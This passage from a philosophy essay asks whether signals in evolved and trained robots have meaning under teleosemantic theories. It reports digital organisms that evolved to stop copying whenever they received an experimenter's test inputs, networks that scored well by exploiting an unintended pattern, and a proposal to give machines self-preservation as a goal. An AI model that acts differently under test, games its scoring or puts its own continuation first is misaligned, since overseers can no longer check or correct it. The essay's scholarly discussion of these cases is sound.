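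But the light never became useless, and robots remained slightly attracted to it on average until the end. As the light became less informative, robots responded to it less, so lighting up at the food put a robot at less of a disadvantage. Selection against doing so weakened, while mutation kept producing robots that did it. The population ended up mixed, with about a third of the robots avoiding blue and 11.2% lighting up more than half the time when they were at the food.

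A light that robots mostly switch off at the food can still lead others there, because several robots can gather at the food. On average, robots at the food lit up 13% of the time. Suppose that a robot's light is on 30% of the time overall. Seeing it lit then lowers the log probability that this robot is at the food by about 1.2 bits, since log₂(0.13/0.30) ≈ −1.2. But eight robots can eat at once, and together they would show about one light on average, while a lone robot elsewhere can never show more than one.

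Floreano and colleagues had called this behaviour deceptive, as did National Geographic in the title *Robots evolve to deceive one another*. Mitri withdrew the description in a later thesis, concluding that the robots "did not evolve to deceive each other" but concealed information. This fits the evidence better, because Mitri and colleagues measured selection against lighting up at the food, which is what concealment requires. To show that lights at the poison were a lure, an experimenter would have to find that robots did better by lighting up there than by staying dark.

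### Relatedness in five steps

Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2010), in *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots*, bred robots as individuals but varied the number of clones in each group of eight. They defined relatedness as the probability that a signal's receiver is a clone of its sender. In a group of seven clones and one stranger, for example, 42 of the 56 pairs of sender and receiver are clones, so relatedness is 0.75. They evolved 30 populations at each of five levels of relatedness: 0, 0.25, 0.54, 0.75 and 1.

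To measure how reliable the lights were, the researchers divided each robot's view into quarters, ranked these by the amount of blue light in them, and recorded how often the food lay in the quarter of each rank. If these shares are w₁ to w₄, the uncertainty about the food's direction is H = −Σ wᵢ ln wᵢ, and reliability is (ln 4 − H)/ln 4. Reliability is 0 if the food is equally often in every quarter and 1 if it is always in a quarter of the same rank. If the food were in the brightest quarter 70% of the time and in each of the others 10% of the time, reliability would be 0.32. It would be the same if the brightest and dimmest quarters swapped shares. The index therefore measures how much information the light gives about the food's direction, but not whether the food tends to be towards the light or away from it.

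Reliability increased with relatedness (a correlation of 0.58), and populations with more reliable lights performed better (0.84). More closely related robots also lit up more at the food and less at the poison. Biologists explain such results by *kin selection*. A robot that loses its place at the food to a clone has still helped its own genes to spread. In other populations, robots could light up but could not see blue. Relatedness made no significant difference to their performance, which is good evidence that relatedness affected performance through the lights.

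At relatedness 0, robots that could see blue did worse than robots that couldn't. Mitri and colleagues attribute this to robots concealing the food, but some robots must also have lost points by responding to blue. Concealment alone should at most have lowered their scores to those of the robots that couldn't see blue, which got no help from the lights.

Mitri's thesis found such robots in the earlier experiment. The 2.3% of robots most strongly attracted to or repelled by blue scored close to zero, and the thesis attributes the fall in performance to them. But if 2.3% of robots score zero, the average falls by only about 2.3%, roughly half of the 4.7% loss.

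### Whether rivals' signals mean anything

Suppose an unrelated robot lights up at the poison, and another robot, still drawn to blue, drives over to it. The second robot has made a mistake, but it is less clear whether the light was false or had no meaning.

Most teleosemanticists who use the sender-receiver model require the sender and receiver to cooperate. According to Artiga's *Signaling without Cooperation*, this means that the two must have evolved together, so that each has been able to do its job partly because the other did its own. Senders that gained nothing from the receivers' response would stop signalling, and receivers that gained nothing from the signals would come to ignore them. Their interests need only partly overlap.

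By this standard, the light has meaning in the three cooperative treatments but not among the rivals. The rivals evolved to approach blue light because it led to food, but they never evolved to light up near food. They first lit up at random, and selection then favoured those that stayed dark near food.

The philosophers Kim Sterelny and Ulrich Stegmann have challenged the requirement with examples of predators that imitate their prey's signals. A hungry female *Photuris versicolor* firefly answers the flash of a male of another species as a willing female of his species would, then eats him when he comes. Her flash seems to mean that a willing female is present, since this explains why the male approaches. Yet the two have no common interest, and her species did not evolve to flash when willing females of his species were present. Stegmann concludes that a signal's content depends only on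 what its consumer needs. On his view, the rival robots' light means *food here* and is false when they shine it near the poison.

Artiga offers three ways of keeping the requirement:

- The predator's flash is not a signal, and the male mistakes it for one. The larvae of one beetle cluster together so that they look and smell like a female bee. Male bees try to mate with the cluster, but nobody concludes that it is a bee.
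- The flash inherits its meaning from the flashes of genuine females, because evolution copied it from them.
- The predator's light-producing mechanism belongs to the same biological kind as the mechanism it imitates. Mechanisms of this kind persist because genuine females use them to attract mates, so there is enough cooperation between the kind as a whole and the males.

Artiga admits that the last proposal is the most radical. It implies that the predator's mechanism fails at one of its functions every time it brings her a meal. He accepts this, because anyone who thinks the flash is false already agrees that something has gone wrong.

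Only the proposal that the flash is not a signal applies to the robots. The other two apply only where dishonest signals copy honest ones, and the rival populations never had honest signals, because the lights that first drew robots to the food came on at random.

Even if the rivals' light isn't a signal, a robot that responds to it can still be in error. When the robot sees blue, its camera sends an input to the links that control its tracks. The camera and tracks belong to the same robot and share its interests, so this internal signal meets the cooperation requirement. Steering by the input helped earlier robots when there was food in the direction of the light. The input therefore means *food that way*, and it is false when the light is at the poison. The light itself isn't false, just as a mirage isn't false when a traveller mistakes it for water.

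Stegmann's theory avoids two separate verdicts, but it counts many things as representations. Tree rings and smoke would represent things if some creature had evolved to use them. The lights in the random-light experiment would also count, because robots evolved to follow them. A light that came on by chance would be true at the food and false a metre away, even though nothing about the sender had ever made it more likely to light up in one place than the other. The theory can also make a signal's content depend on who happens to see it. Jumping spiders hunt male wolf spiders by watching for their courtship displays. Artiga points out that if only a jumping spider saw a particular display, the display would mean that there was food nearby.

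The cooperation requirement has its own drawback, which is that it sets no sharp boundary. Even at a relatedness of 0.25, populations with more reliable lights performed better, at least when lighting up carried no penalty. The robots in those groups were partly rivals and partly kin, and a little common interest seems to have been enough to make the light useful.

### From simulated robots to real ones

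Floreano and colleagues evolved their controllers in a simulator. With real robots in a single arena, each generation would have taken 1,000 minutes (ten one-minute trials for each of 100 colonies), and 500 generations of one population would have taken 347 days. The simulator modelled the physics of an existing robot, the s-bot, which is 12 centimetres across. The team later loaded evolved controllers into real s-bots and found that they produced the same behaviour as in simulation, although the paper gives no measurements of how closely the behaviour matched.

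These s-bots had never competed for food, and their lights had never helped another robot. On a historical theory, their lights have meaning only if the controllers kept their selected functions when the team copied them into the s-bots.

The s-bot's controller satisfies Millikan's definition, since it is a copy of earlier controllers and exists because of what they did. It doesn't matter that it has done nothing useful since. Engineers designed the s-bot's lamp and the simulator imitated it, so the lamp's function comes from its makers, while the function of the links that switch it on comes from selection.

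By Artiga's reasoning about copied behaviour in fish, a controller can keep its function when it is copied from a simulation into a machine. Fathead minnows that have learned to fear pike pass on their fright response to other minnows. Brook sticklebacks learn it from the minnows and can pass it back to minnows that have never met a pike. Artiga argues that this is one behaviour, copied from fish to fish, even though the two species have different bodies. A controller in a machine can likewise be the same type of thing as one in a simulation, despite the differences between them.

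However, the minnows and sticklebacks fear the same pike, whereas the robots evolved with a simulated disc and were then tested with a real one. The simulated lights were useful because they led other robots to a place where the computer added points to their scores. If the lights represent a place where robots score points, a real s-bot that lights up on grey paper is wrong whenever nobody is keeping score. If they represent grey floor, as Neander's approach suggests, the s-bot is right. A follower of Millikan could agree with Neander about this case, but only by describing the earlier successes broadly enough to cover both the simulated and the real arena. Using the scores of real s-bots to select further generations would remove the difficulty, because real discs would then help to explain why the later controllers exist.

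## Robots that evolve without a goal set by the experimenter

Every population described so far evolved under a score that somebody had chosen. Floreano and colleagues gave points for time spent at the food, and Acerbi and Parisi took points away for moving while the pain unit was on. Such scores are normal practice, and *Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics* (Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis) surveys the ones in use. These scores are a problem for teleosemantics, because selection can give a signal original content only if the selection doesn't depend on anyone's intentions.

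Anyone who thinks evolved robots have original content therefore seems to face a dilemma. If the experimenter's goal makes the selection intentional, a harm signal has borrowed content, like the retracting finger's, even though it evolved. If the experimenter's goal makes no difference to the signal's content, it is hard to see why the engineers' goal made a difference to the finger's.

One response is to do without the score.

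### Controllers that spread by radio

Bredeche, Montanier and colleagues, in *Environment-driven Distributed Evolutionary Adaptation in a Population of Autonomous Robotic Agents*, let robots pass controllers directly to one another. Every robot runs the same procedure:

1. It loads a controller, which in the first generation is random.
2. For 400 time steps it moves as the controller directs. It also keeps broadcasting a copy of the controller to any robot within a short radio range, and stores the copies it receives.
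3. At the end of this time it deletes its own controller, however well it has done.
4. It picks one of the stored copies at random, alters it slightly and loads it.
5. It deletes the other copies and starts again. A robot that received no copies has no controller, so it stands still until another robot comes close enough to supply one.

Some controllers spread faster than others, even though nothing in this procedure compares them. Suppose each robot stores five copies in a generation, so each copy has a one-in-five chance of being selected. A controller that takes its robot past ten others gets ten chances and leaves two copies on average. One that keeps its robot in a corner, where it meets only two others, leaves 0.4 on average. If every robot meets every other, these differences disappear. Each controller then leaves one copy on average, and which ones last is a matter of chance.

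The researchers simulated 100 robots in an arena with a few obstacles. Each robot could sense nearby objects, its own energy level, and the direction and distance of the nearest food. The robots needed no food for 75 generations, then abruptly began to need it. A robot used one unit of energy per step and got 100 from each piece of food, so it needed four pieces to last a generation. If its energy ran out, it stopped and lost its controller.

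Food was scarce by design. There were 2,000 pieces, and each took 72*n* − 3,200 steps to grow back when *n* robots were active (for *n* between 50 and 100). Even if robots ate every piece as soon as it grew back, the arena could supply only 200,000/(72*n* − 3,200) units per step, while *n* robots used *n* units. This supply is just enough for 79 robots (80.4 units) but too little for 80 (78.1 units).

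Across 100 runs, robots met increasing numbers of other robots during the first 75 generations. The number of active robots dropped when food became necessary and then recovered, and the population died out in only three runs. By the end, robots travelled long distances, which kept them from getting stuck where the food had run out. Under some conditions, they also drove towards food they had detected.

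These trends do not prove that the later controllers were better at spreading, so Bredeche and colleagues staged more than 1,000 "battles". For each battle, they took one controller from each of ten generations, loaded each into ten robots and switched off mutation. After 100 further generations, they counted the copies of each controller. Controllers from later generations had taken over more robots on average. Chance alone would not produce this pattern, so it is good evidence of selection.

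### A sun that gives no energy

In a second experiment, the robots needed no food, and the arena was empty except for a "sun" that they could sense but that did nothing for them. Every 50 generations, the sun moved to the opposite end of the arena. The researchers varied the number of robots from 10 to 80 and tried three radio ranges. They then sorted one run from each combination by hand.

| Outcome | Share of runs |
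|---|---|
| Robots gather at the sun | 59% |
| Robots gather at the end away from the sun | 8% |
| Both habits in one population | 3% |
| Other or changing habits | 10% |
| Population dies out | 20% |

With 50 robots or more, 85% of runs ended with the whole population heading for the sun. The sun was useful because it gave the robots somewhere to meet.

The team then ran the procedure on up to 20 real e-pucks, wheeled robots seven centimetres across. In the run they describe in most detail, all 19 robots eventually became active, most of them near the sun. When an experimenter moved the sun to the other end, the number of active robots fell to 14, then rose to 18 as the robots followed it. Habits were less stable than in the large simulated populations, and the robots sometimes lost one habit and took up another.

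In Millikan's procedure, the consumer of the sun sensor's signal is the part of the controller that steers. Steering towards the sun helped a controller spread when other robots were at the sun or on their way there, so the signal means roughly *robots are gathering that way*. If somebody put a sun-following robot into a population that gathers at the opposite end, the robot's signal would be false. On Neander's theory, the same signal would mean *sun that way* and would be true.

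Bredeche and colleagues had expected that some robots might use the sun as a meeting place. But they did not decide whether robots would go towards or away from it, just as Floreano and colleagues did not decide whether blue light would mean food or poison.

The same method would work for the one-sensor robot. If robots with ruined wheels can't reach other robots, controllers that back away from dark, hot floor will spread without any reward for distance. The energy sensor in Bredeche and colleagues' robots provided something similar to a harm signal. Robots low on energy tended to favour areas with few obstacles. However, the researchers inferred this from the robots' paths and did not report disconnecting the sensor to see whether the tendency disappeared.

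### What the experimenters still chose

The experimenters still made choices after removing the score. They arranged for controllers to pass between robots that came close, so it helped to meet others. They gave stranded simulated robots new energy so that the population would not gradually die out. In the small real arena, a robot could easily meet all the others, which would have ended selection, so they limited each robot's store to the first 17 controllers it received. They also gave a new random controller to any real robot that had stood idle for five generations. Their practical aim was to produce robots that could cope with surroundings their designers knew nothing about.

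Digital organisms resemble these robots in some ways. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes selection by a fitness function from experiments in which programs compete for limited resources, such as the processor time they need to copy their own code. Bredeche and colleagues' controllers compete for robots instead of processor time. But digital organisms copy themselves, while the controllers rely on a fixed copying procedure that cannot evolve.

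Experimenters can also add goals back to either kind of system. Some digital organisms get extra processor time for performing tasks. *Comparison of Selection Methods in On-line Distributed Evolutionary Robotics* (2015) describes an extension of Bredeche and colleagues' method that adds pressure to perform tasks, such as collecting several kinds of item. There are many intermediate cases between a detailed scoring rule and a bare arena. If any human goal in the background makes content derived, then even the sun-followers' content is derived.

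### Breeding

Lehman and colleagues compare a fitness function to the choices of a horse breeder who mates the fastest animals. Bred traits clearly have functions. If breeders choose fast horses for many generations, and larger hearts make horses faster, the extra size acquires the function of supplying more oxygen to the muscles, even if the breeders know nothing about oxygen.

The comparison with breeding shows that people with a purpose can give rise to selected functions, but not that those functions can support original content. A pointer is a dog that freezes with its nose towards a hidden bird, because hunters kept and bred the dogs that did this. The brain state that makes it freeze is about a bird, and few people would say that it gets this content from hunters. But dogs descend from wolves, which could detect birds before anyone bred them. The pointer may have inherited its original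 intentionality from wolves and owe only the freezing to breeders. An evolved robot starts with random connections, so it has no earlier content to inherit.

### Networks that ignored the poison

A second reply is that evolution has sometimes produced results that nobody wanted. Lehman and colleagues give the example of an experiment by Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune on how neural networks learn new things without losing what they already know. Simulated agents met a series of objects, some edible and some poisonous, and received a reward or punishment for eating them. Apples might be food and mushrooms poison in one generation, and the reverse in the next. The researchers expected agents to evolve the ability to learn which objects were safe.

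Some networks scored very well even though they had almost no internal connections and used little of their sensor input. The researchers had accidentally presented food and poison in strict alternation, so a network could eat every other object without identifying any of them, using only its most recent reward.

Suppose that a reward switches on a state that makes the network refuse the next object. In the past, refusing helped when that object was poison, so by Millikan's procedure the state means *the next object is poison*. The researchers had wanted a state that meant that an object of this particular kind was poisonous. They randomized the order of the objects, which removed the pattern that had made the first state useful. If the old networks had faced the new order, with equal numbers of food and poison, their signal would have been false about half the time. The signal's content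 can't have come from the researchers' intentions, because they intended a different content and did not know about the pattern.

Some unintended results are mere side effects, like the heart's thump, but reversing the last reward was exactly what raised these networks' scores.

Even so, surprise cannot be what makes content original. If an experiment had gone to plan, it would be odd to conclude that the networks' content was borrowed merely because the researchers had guessed correctly. Lehman and colleagues chose their stories from 90 submissions because they were surprising, so the collection is poor evidence of how often experiments go to plan. But the surprising cases do show that selection can fix a content by itself, which suggests that it also does so when the result matches what the experimenter wanted.

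### Causing selection without supplying content

Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines*, points out that something outside a thing can help explain it without making it derived. His shirt is white partly because he managed not to drip coffee on it that morning, but its colour isn't derived from his care with the coffee. Nanay thinks that calling a computer's intentionality derived implies that the programmer's design is sufficient to explain what the computer's states are supposed to do. He was criticizing Dennett's claim that human intentionality is derived, but the point also applies to evolved robots. What Bredeche and colleagues intended is not sufficient to explain why a robot's sun signal has the function of bringing it to the sun rather than to the opposite end.

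We can test this more directly by removing the intention. If a drop of solder accidentally joined the one-sensor robot's light sensor to its motor, the robot would reverse on dark floor, but the link would have no function, because the designed link gets its function from the engineer's intention. Now suppose someone started the robots' evolution by accidentally leaning on a keyboard. The same controllers would fail on hot floor and the same ones would spread. The evolved link would still exist because of what earlier links did, so it would keep its selected function. This answers the second half of the dilemma. A goal matters in the finger's case because the finger's function depends on it, but the evolved link's function depends on which controllers worked.

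A trait can even evolve against the experimenter's intentions. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. Lehman and colleagues report that he paused the system at every mutation, tested the mutant separately and eliminated it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while and then rose again. The organisms had evolved to stop copying whenever they received the inputs he used in the test. On Millikan's theory, the state that stopped them means something like *test in progress*. Ofria's intention created the danger, but it doesn't give the state its content. Similarly, a hawk's desire to eat mice puts them in danger, but nobody thinks that a hawk's intentions are what make a mouse's alarm about hawks.

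Minds can therefore be part of the selecting environment. A harder case would be an experimenter who watches each robot and keeps the ones whose signal she considers a good detector of dark floor. She resembles the franchise holder in Dennett's story, who picks the coin-tester because it can detect quarter-balboas. We can't explain why the signal lasted without mentioning what she thought it was for, so its content looks borrowed from her. The explanation involves no such thought when the rule rewards distance or when controllers spread by radio.

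### Whether anything is at stake for the robot

Some philosophers would deny that these robots represent anything, even if nobody's intentions had played any part, because they think meaning requires a creature for which things can go well or badly. Bredeche and colleagues' simulation gives this objection some support. Running out of energy doesn't harm a robot, which waits, receives more and later loads another controller. It loses only its old controller, which it would have deleted even if it had found plenty of food.

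Accounts of function based on *self-maintenance* develop the idea. The philosopher Mark Bickhard starts from a candle flame, which melts the wax and draws in the air it needs to keep burning. On his view, a process has a function when it helps keep such a system going. Living things can also adjust what they do to suit conditions. A bacterium keeps swimming when sugar is increasing and turns when it isn't. By swimming on, it in effect anticipates that doing so will help keep it alive, which is false if the substance is saccharin. Bickhard therefore explains how error is possible in terms of what the system needs now, without appealing to its ancestors.

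Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, set conditions for functions that a flame does not meet. They define functions as causal relations subject to *closure*, which roughly means that the parts of a system help to maintain one another. A heart keeps blood moving to the lungs, gut and muscles, which provide what it needs to keep beating. The system must also be *differentiated*, with parts that contribute in different ways. As in Wright's formula, a part exists because of its effects, but this account explains that by the organism's present organization instead of its evolutionary past. It also gives a standard for what the parts should do that doesn't depend on anyone's purposes, since the organism cannot continue unless its parts do these things. Garson objects that many simple systems that nobody would call alive also have closure.

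The one-sensor robot would fail the test. Reversing protects its wheels, but the wheels and the sensor don't make or repair each other. If somebody switches the robot off for a year, it will start again undamaged, whereas an animal whose chemistry stopped for a year would normally be dead.

The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo drew a similar lesson for robotics in the early 2000s. He argued that an evolved robot could behave as if it had purposes even if its continued existence did not depend on achieving them. He proposed giving robots internal processes that their behaviour had to keep stable. In one simulation he evolved light-seeking robots whose neural connections changed whenever a neuron's activity left a set range. When he swapped the left and right light sensors, the robots at first moved away from the light, but some later recovered, although their ancestors had never faced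 this problem. These robots were more flexible, but Di Paolo had chosen the range himself, and a robot whose neurons left it would have continued to exist.

### Vulnerable machines

Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio propose building machines that could fall apart. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), they note that researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals without asking whose goals they are. They think an intelligent agent should have self-preservation as a goal of its own. Living things depend on *homeostasis*, the process that keeps conditions such as temperature within survivable limits. According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, Man and Damasio expect soft robotics to supply the materials for vulnerable machines, which would sense their internal state and act to reduce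 threats to it.

Their subject is feeling, and the claim that there is no meaning without vulnerability is a further step. Teleosemanticists reject that step because they think a signal's content depends on a history of selection, not on the welfare of whatever uses the signal. A honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies, and the sting releases a scent that brings other workers to attack. The scent means that there is an intruder, because attacking intruders protected earlier hives. It means this even though the bees that respond are likely to die too. Neander's definition also makes an item's function depend on the spread of genes, and what spreads a gene need not be good for the animal that carries it.

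A defender of self-maintenance can answer that a bee is at least alive. The example shows that a signal can have content when responding to it harms the responder, but not that a signal can have content in something that cannot be harmed at all. The robots that followed the sun are a better test of whether it can. A robot that met no others had to stand still until one came near, but waiting did it no damage. On Mossio and colleagues' account, following the sun had no function, because a robot's parts did not maintain one another. Bickhard might say it had one, since meeting others kept a robot moving. But a robot kept moving because of the controllers it received, whereas sun-following spread because of the copies that robots sent out. It is hard to explain why populations steered by the sun without mentioning those copies, which the selection account includes and the self-maintenance accounts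 leave out.

Bickhard also objects to historical theories because he thinks that a system represents only if it can, at least sometimes, discover its own errors, and no creature can consult its evolutionary past. A sun-following robot among robots that gather elsewhere would wait at the sun with no way to discover that its signal was false. Teleosemanticists can reply that a system can be wrong without being able to find out, just as a person who dies believing a false rumour was still wrong. Detecting one's own errors may be necessary for learning from them, but it is a demanding condition to place on every signal.

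Vulnerability still matters to teleosemantics in a limited way. If the one-sensor robot's wheels had been indestructible from the start, the link would probably never have spread, and the signal would not have come to mean *hot floor*.

Man and Damasio's machine would be vulnerable from the start. If its designers installed the goal of self-preservation, a teleosemanticist would say that its warning signals still had the content the designers gave them. A follower of Mossio and colleagues might say that the signals had functions of their own as soon as the machine's parts began to maintain one another.

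## Identical robots with different histories

If a signal's content depends on history, two robots with identical parts can have signals with different meanings, and one robot's signal may mean nothing. Many philosophers find this the hardest consequence of teleosemantics to believe. Four copies of the one-sensor robot can illustrate it.

In each copy, the link between the harm signal and the motor has a strength, or weight, *w*. The weight sets the probability *p* that the robot reverses when the signal comes on:

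p = 1/(1 + e^(−w))

At a weight of 0 the robot reverses half the time, and at a weight of 4 it reverses 98% of the time. All four robots have a weight of 4. They also have a circuit that can change the weight after a penalty, but it is now off in all of them. Only their histories differ:

- The *evolved* robot has its weight because controllers with high weights covered more distance, so the computer copied them.
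- The *trained* robot started with a weight of 0. Penalties for lost energy raised the weight to 4 during the robot's own lifetime, and an engineer then switched off the learning circuit.
- The *copied* robot has a new body, into which an engineer loaded the evolved robot's weight.
- The *chance* robot came together when an earthquake struck a workshop, and its weight is a fluke.

All four robots will almost certainly back away from a cool dark patch. The table shows what the harm signal means in each robot according to different theories.

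| Theory | Evolved | Trained | Copied | Chance (when new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Millikan | hot floor | hot floor | hot floor | nothing |
| Neander | dark floor | dark floor, by design | dark floor | nothing |
| Dretske in 1988, strict standard | dark floor, but this doesn't explain what the robot does | dark floor, and this explains what the robot does | as for the evolved robot | nothing |
| Shea | hot floor | hot floor | hot floor | nothing |
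| Nanay, adapted to robots | hot floor | hot floor | hot floor | hot floor |

Neander's verdict on the trained robot refers to design because the penalties changed the link between the sensor and the motor but left the sensor as its makers built it.

### What a penalty does to the weight

The trained robot uses a standard rule from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that deals with learning from reward and punishment:

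new w = old w + 0.1 × reward × (a − p)

Here *a* is 1 if the robot reversed and 0 if it rolled forward. As before, rolling forward over a hot patch drains 10 units of energy and reversing off a cool one wastes 1, so the rewards are −10 and −1. The other two combinations have a reward of 0.

Suppose the robot starts with a weight of 0 and rolls forward onto its first dark patch, which is hot. The new weight is 0 + 0.1 × (−10) × (0 − 0.5) = 0.5, and the probability of reversing next time rises from 50% to 62%. If the next patch is cool and the robot reverses, the weight becomes 0.5 + 0.1 × (−1) × (1 − 0.62), or about 0.46. The hot patch changed the weight about 13 times as much as the cool one.

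When the robot reverses off a hot patch, the reward is 0 and the weight stays the same, so successful reversals did not strengthen the link. This seems to be a problem for the claim that the link's function is to get the robot off hot floor, since a function is supposed to be something that past items did. Shea discusses a similar case, in which a rat in a tank of water learns to reach a platform hidden below the surface because swimming is unpleasant. He counts reaching the platform as the function of what the rat has learned, even though the feedback came from not reaching it. By the same reasoning, the link's function is to get the robot off hot floor, because staying there raised the weight.

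### Why Dretske preferred learning

Critics of historical theories often complain that these theories give content no role in causing behavior. The motor reverses because a current reaches it, and what happened to other robots years ago adds nothing to that current. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske answered by separating two questions. The first is why the motor reversed just now, and the answer is that the signal came on. The second is why the signal makes the motor reverse, instead of speeding it up or doing nothing.

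In the trained robot, the answer to this second question involves what the signal indicated. The link grew stronger because, when the signal came on, this robot was on a kind of floor that drained its energy. Dretske thought that content explains behaviour only when a process in the individual connects a state to a movement because of what the state indicates.

The evolved robot had its link before it first touched a floor. What its ancestors' signals indicated may explain why the population is full of robots with the link, but Dretske denied that this explains why any particular robot has it. Similarly, if an orchestra accepts only people who can read music, that rule explains why all its members can read music, but it doesn't explain why the cellist can, since she learned by taking lessons.

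The comparison with the orchestra is less convincing when selection works over many generations. Suppose the first controllers had weights between −1 and 1, and each copy differed only slightly from its parent. A controller with a weight of 4 appeared later because robots with weights of 1, then 2, then 3 left more copies, so mutation started from a higher weight each time. Without that selection, this robot would almost certainly have had a lower weight, so selection helps explain the robot itself and not just the population.

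Dretske wanted a creature's own states to explain what it does, so he could still object that the signals responsible for the link belonged to other robots. But the signals that strengthened the trained robot's link are also in the past, and today's signal played no part in strengthening it.

### Functions without evolution

Shea's theory gives learning and evolution equal standing. He bases content on *task functions*. An outcome is a task function if a system produces it robustly (roughly, under a range of conditions) and either someone designed the system to produce it or one of three processes stabilized it: evolution, learning from feedback, or helping the organism to persist. Shea includes design because designed systems behave like the others, but he doesn't count it as a source of original content, since content from design depends on what the designer thinks.

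These sources can conflict. A rat that learns to press a lever that stimulates its brain's reward centres gains a new task function, although pressing the lever doesn't help it survive or reproduce. If an engineer switched on the evolved robot's learning circuit and penalized it for leaving hot floor, the robot would likewise acquire a function that worked against its evolved one.

Garson's wider notion of selection, which doesn't require copying, gives a similar result. According to Roloff's *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, Garson thinks this extension is necessary because Millikan's theory can't assign functions to behaviour that an animal learns through reward and punishment. A follower of Millikan can answer that a learning mechanism gives a new habit its function, just as the chameleon's skin mechanism gives a new pattern its function.

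Whether Millikan or Garson is right makes little difference for an animal, because evolution produced its learning mechanism. It matters more for the trained robot, because an engineer designed its learning circuit. On Millikan's account, the link's function derives from the engineer's intention. On Garson's, the link can get its function from the penalties that made the robot roll forward less often and reverse more often.

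### Whether training a network is selection

There is a similar dispute over large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots. In *The Darwinian mind of the machine*, van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro argue that training these models is very fast evolution rather than learning. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, also argue that training meets the teleosemanticists' demand for a process of selection. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) accepts that the models go through something like learning but says it is less clear that they go through the relevant kind of selection.

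One reason for caution is that evolution makes random changes and keeps those that work, whereas most training uses *gradient descent*. A program calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the network's error and makes that change, rather than trying out a range of networks and discarding the worst.

The trained robot suggests that this difference matters less than it seems to. Suppose that instead of penalizing the robot, an engineer had labelled every dark patch with the correct response, "reverse". Gradient descent would then use the rule

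new w = old w + 0.1 × (1 − p)

A weight of 0 would rise to 0.05 on the first patch, whatever the robot did and whether or not the patch was hot. The weight would eventually reach 4 even in an arena without heaters. Heat would help explain the link only through the engineer's beliefs about it. Under the penalty rule, the heat itself changed the weight. Content depends on whether the link is there because of its effects, not on whether the changes that produced it were random.

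For language models, this leaves the question of which effects training rewards. In the first stage, a program adjusts the model to predict the next *token* (a word or part of a word) in existing text. *The Vector Grounding Problem* treats this as too narrow a function to connect the model's states with the world, because a prediction succeeds if it matches the text. A model that correctly predicts a false sentence in a newspaper has still succeeded. Many models then go through a second stage, in which people's ratings of their answers help determine how the models are adjusted. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) uses Shea's three processes to ask what counts as success for a model after both stages.

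### Copying a weight

On Millikan's theory, whether the copied robot's weight gets its content from the intentions of the engineer who loaded it depends on how she chose it. If she chose the file because the evolved robot scored well, without knowing what the weight did, the new weight is a copy with the same selected function as the original, like the evolved controllers that Floreano and colleagues loaded into real robots.

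Suppose she had never seen the evolved robot. She knew that most dark patches were hot, worked out that a robot should nearly always reverse on them, and chose a weight of 4. This matches the evolved robot's weight but isn't a copy of it, because she would still have chosen 4 if the evolved robot's weight had been 3. The weight she chose gets its function from her intention, as the retracting finger's comparator did.

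Millikan's definition, at least as roughly stated, doesn't settle the case where she loads the evolved weight only because she needs an arbitrary number to test a memory chip. Her reason for copying it has nothing to do with what it did. But there would have been no file to copy if earlier weights had not worked, so their success is still part of why the copy exists.

### The chance robot and Swampman

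In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning destroyed him in a swamp and, by coincidence, turned other matter nearby into an exact replica of his body. The replica, Swampman, greets Davidson's friends and writes philosophy papers. Davidson accepted that Swampman would have no thoughts, but many critics find this absurd and use the story against historical theories. In *Teleosemantics and Swampman*, the philosopher Dan Ryder reports that sympathetic colleagues he informally surveyed gave this objection as their main reason for not adopting teleosemantics.

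Many teleosemanticists accept that Swampman represents nothing, at least at first. Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, uses a heart attack to explain why. A man has a blocked artery, and at that moment an exact double of him appears by chance, clutching its chest. The man's heart is failing at its function, which is to pump blood, but the organ in the double's chest isn't failing, because nothing has given it a function. Similarly, if the evolved robot and the chance robot both had a cracked solder joint, only the evolved one would be malfunctioning.

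Shea makes the same point about error. He imagines one monkey, created by lightning, that reaches for the grapes it sees, and another that always reaches 15 degrees to the right of them. He thinks neither is right or wrong in any real sense when the monkeys first appear, though people naturally think the second is making a mistake. Right and wrong start to apply once reaching for grapes has fed the first monkey and so helps to explain why it still reaches for them.

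On this view, Swampman would soon begin to have thoughts. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, suggest that the same reasoning could allow content in language models, which have learned but not evolved. Millikan and Neander, according to Lalor, take the stricter view that Swampman can't learn and can only do something that looks like learning, because learning depends on perceptual abilities that get their functions from evolution.

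The chance robot raises a difficulty for Shea's more generous view. Switching on its learning circuit would change little at first, because the robot already reverses off nearly every hot patch, and successful reversals don't change the weight. If its signal acquires content quickly, it must do so because reversing has helped the robot persist. But Shea's definition allows functions to arise from persistence only in *organisms*. He seems to relax this restriction when he describes a toy robot, also produced by an earthquake in a workshop, that gains a function by returning to a power source and recharging. If this example reflects his view better than the definition does, the chance robot's signal means *hot floor* after a few escapes. Otherwise, it means nothing until the robot has made enough mistakes to learn from.

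Lalor would give the chance robot content even sooner. Lalor argues that a single act, such as following a real fly with his eyes, is enough to tie Swampman's states to his surroundings. But one contact probably couldn't settle the content of the robot's signal. The first patch it meets may be both dark and hot, and touching it once doesn't favour *dark floor* over *hot floor*.

### Doubting the intuition

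Another response is to deny that the intuition about Swampman is good evidence. Papineau compares teleosemantics to the discovery that water is H₂O. People can imagine a different liquid that looks and tastes like water, but chemists don't have to account for it. On this view, a theory of representation likewise only has to fit the creatures that exist.

Ryder tries to explain the intuition away. Most philosophers agree that Swampman can't think about Davidson's mother, since he has never met her. Ryder extends this to everything Swampman seems to think about. He compares the brain to a machine that takes in a hat, makes a mould and turns out a small plastic model. The model represents that hat because the hat was its template. If the machine malfunctions and produces a blob that looks like Elvis, the blob doesn't represent Elvis. Swampman's brain cells had no templates, so they represent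 nothing, however well they match the world.

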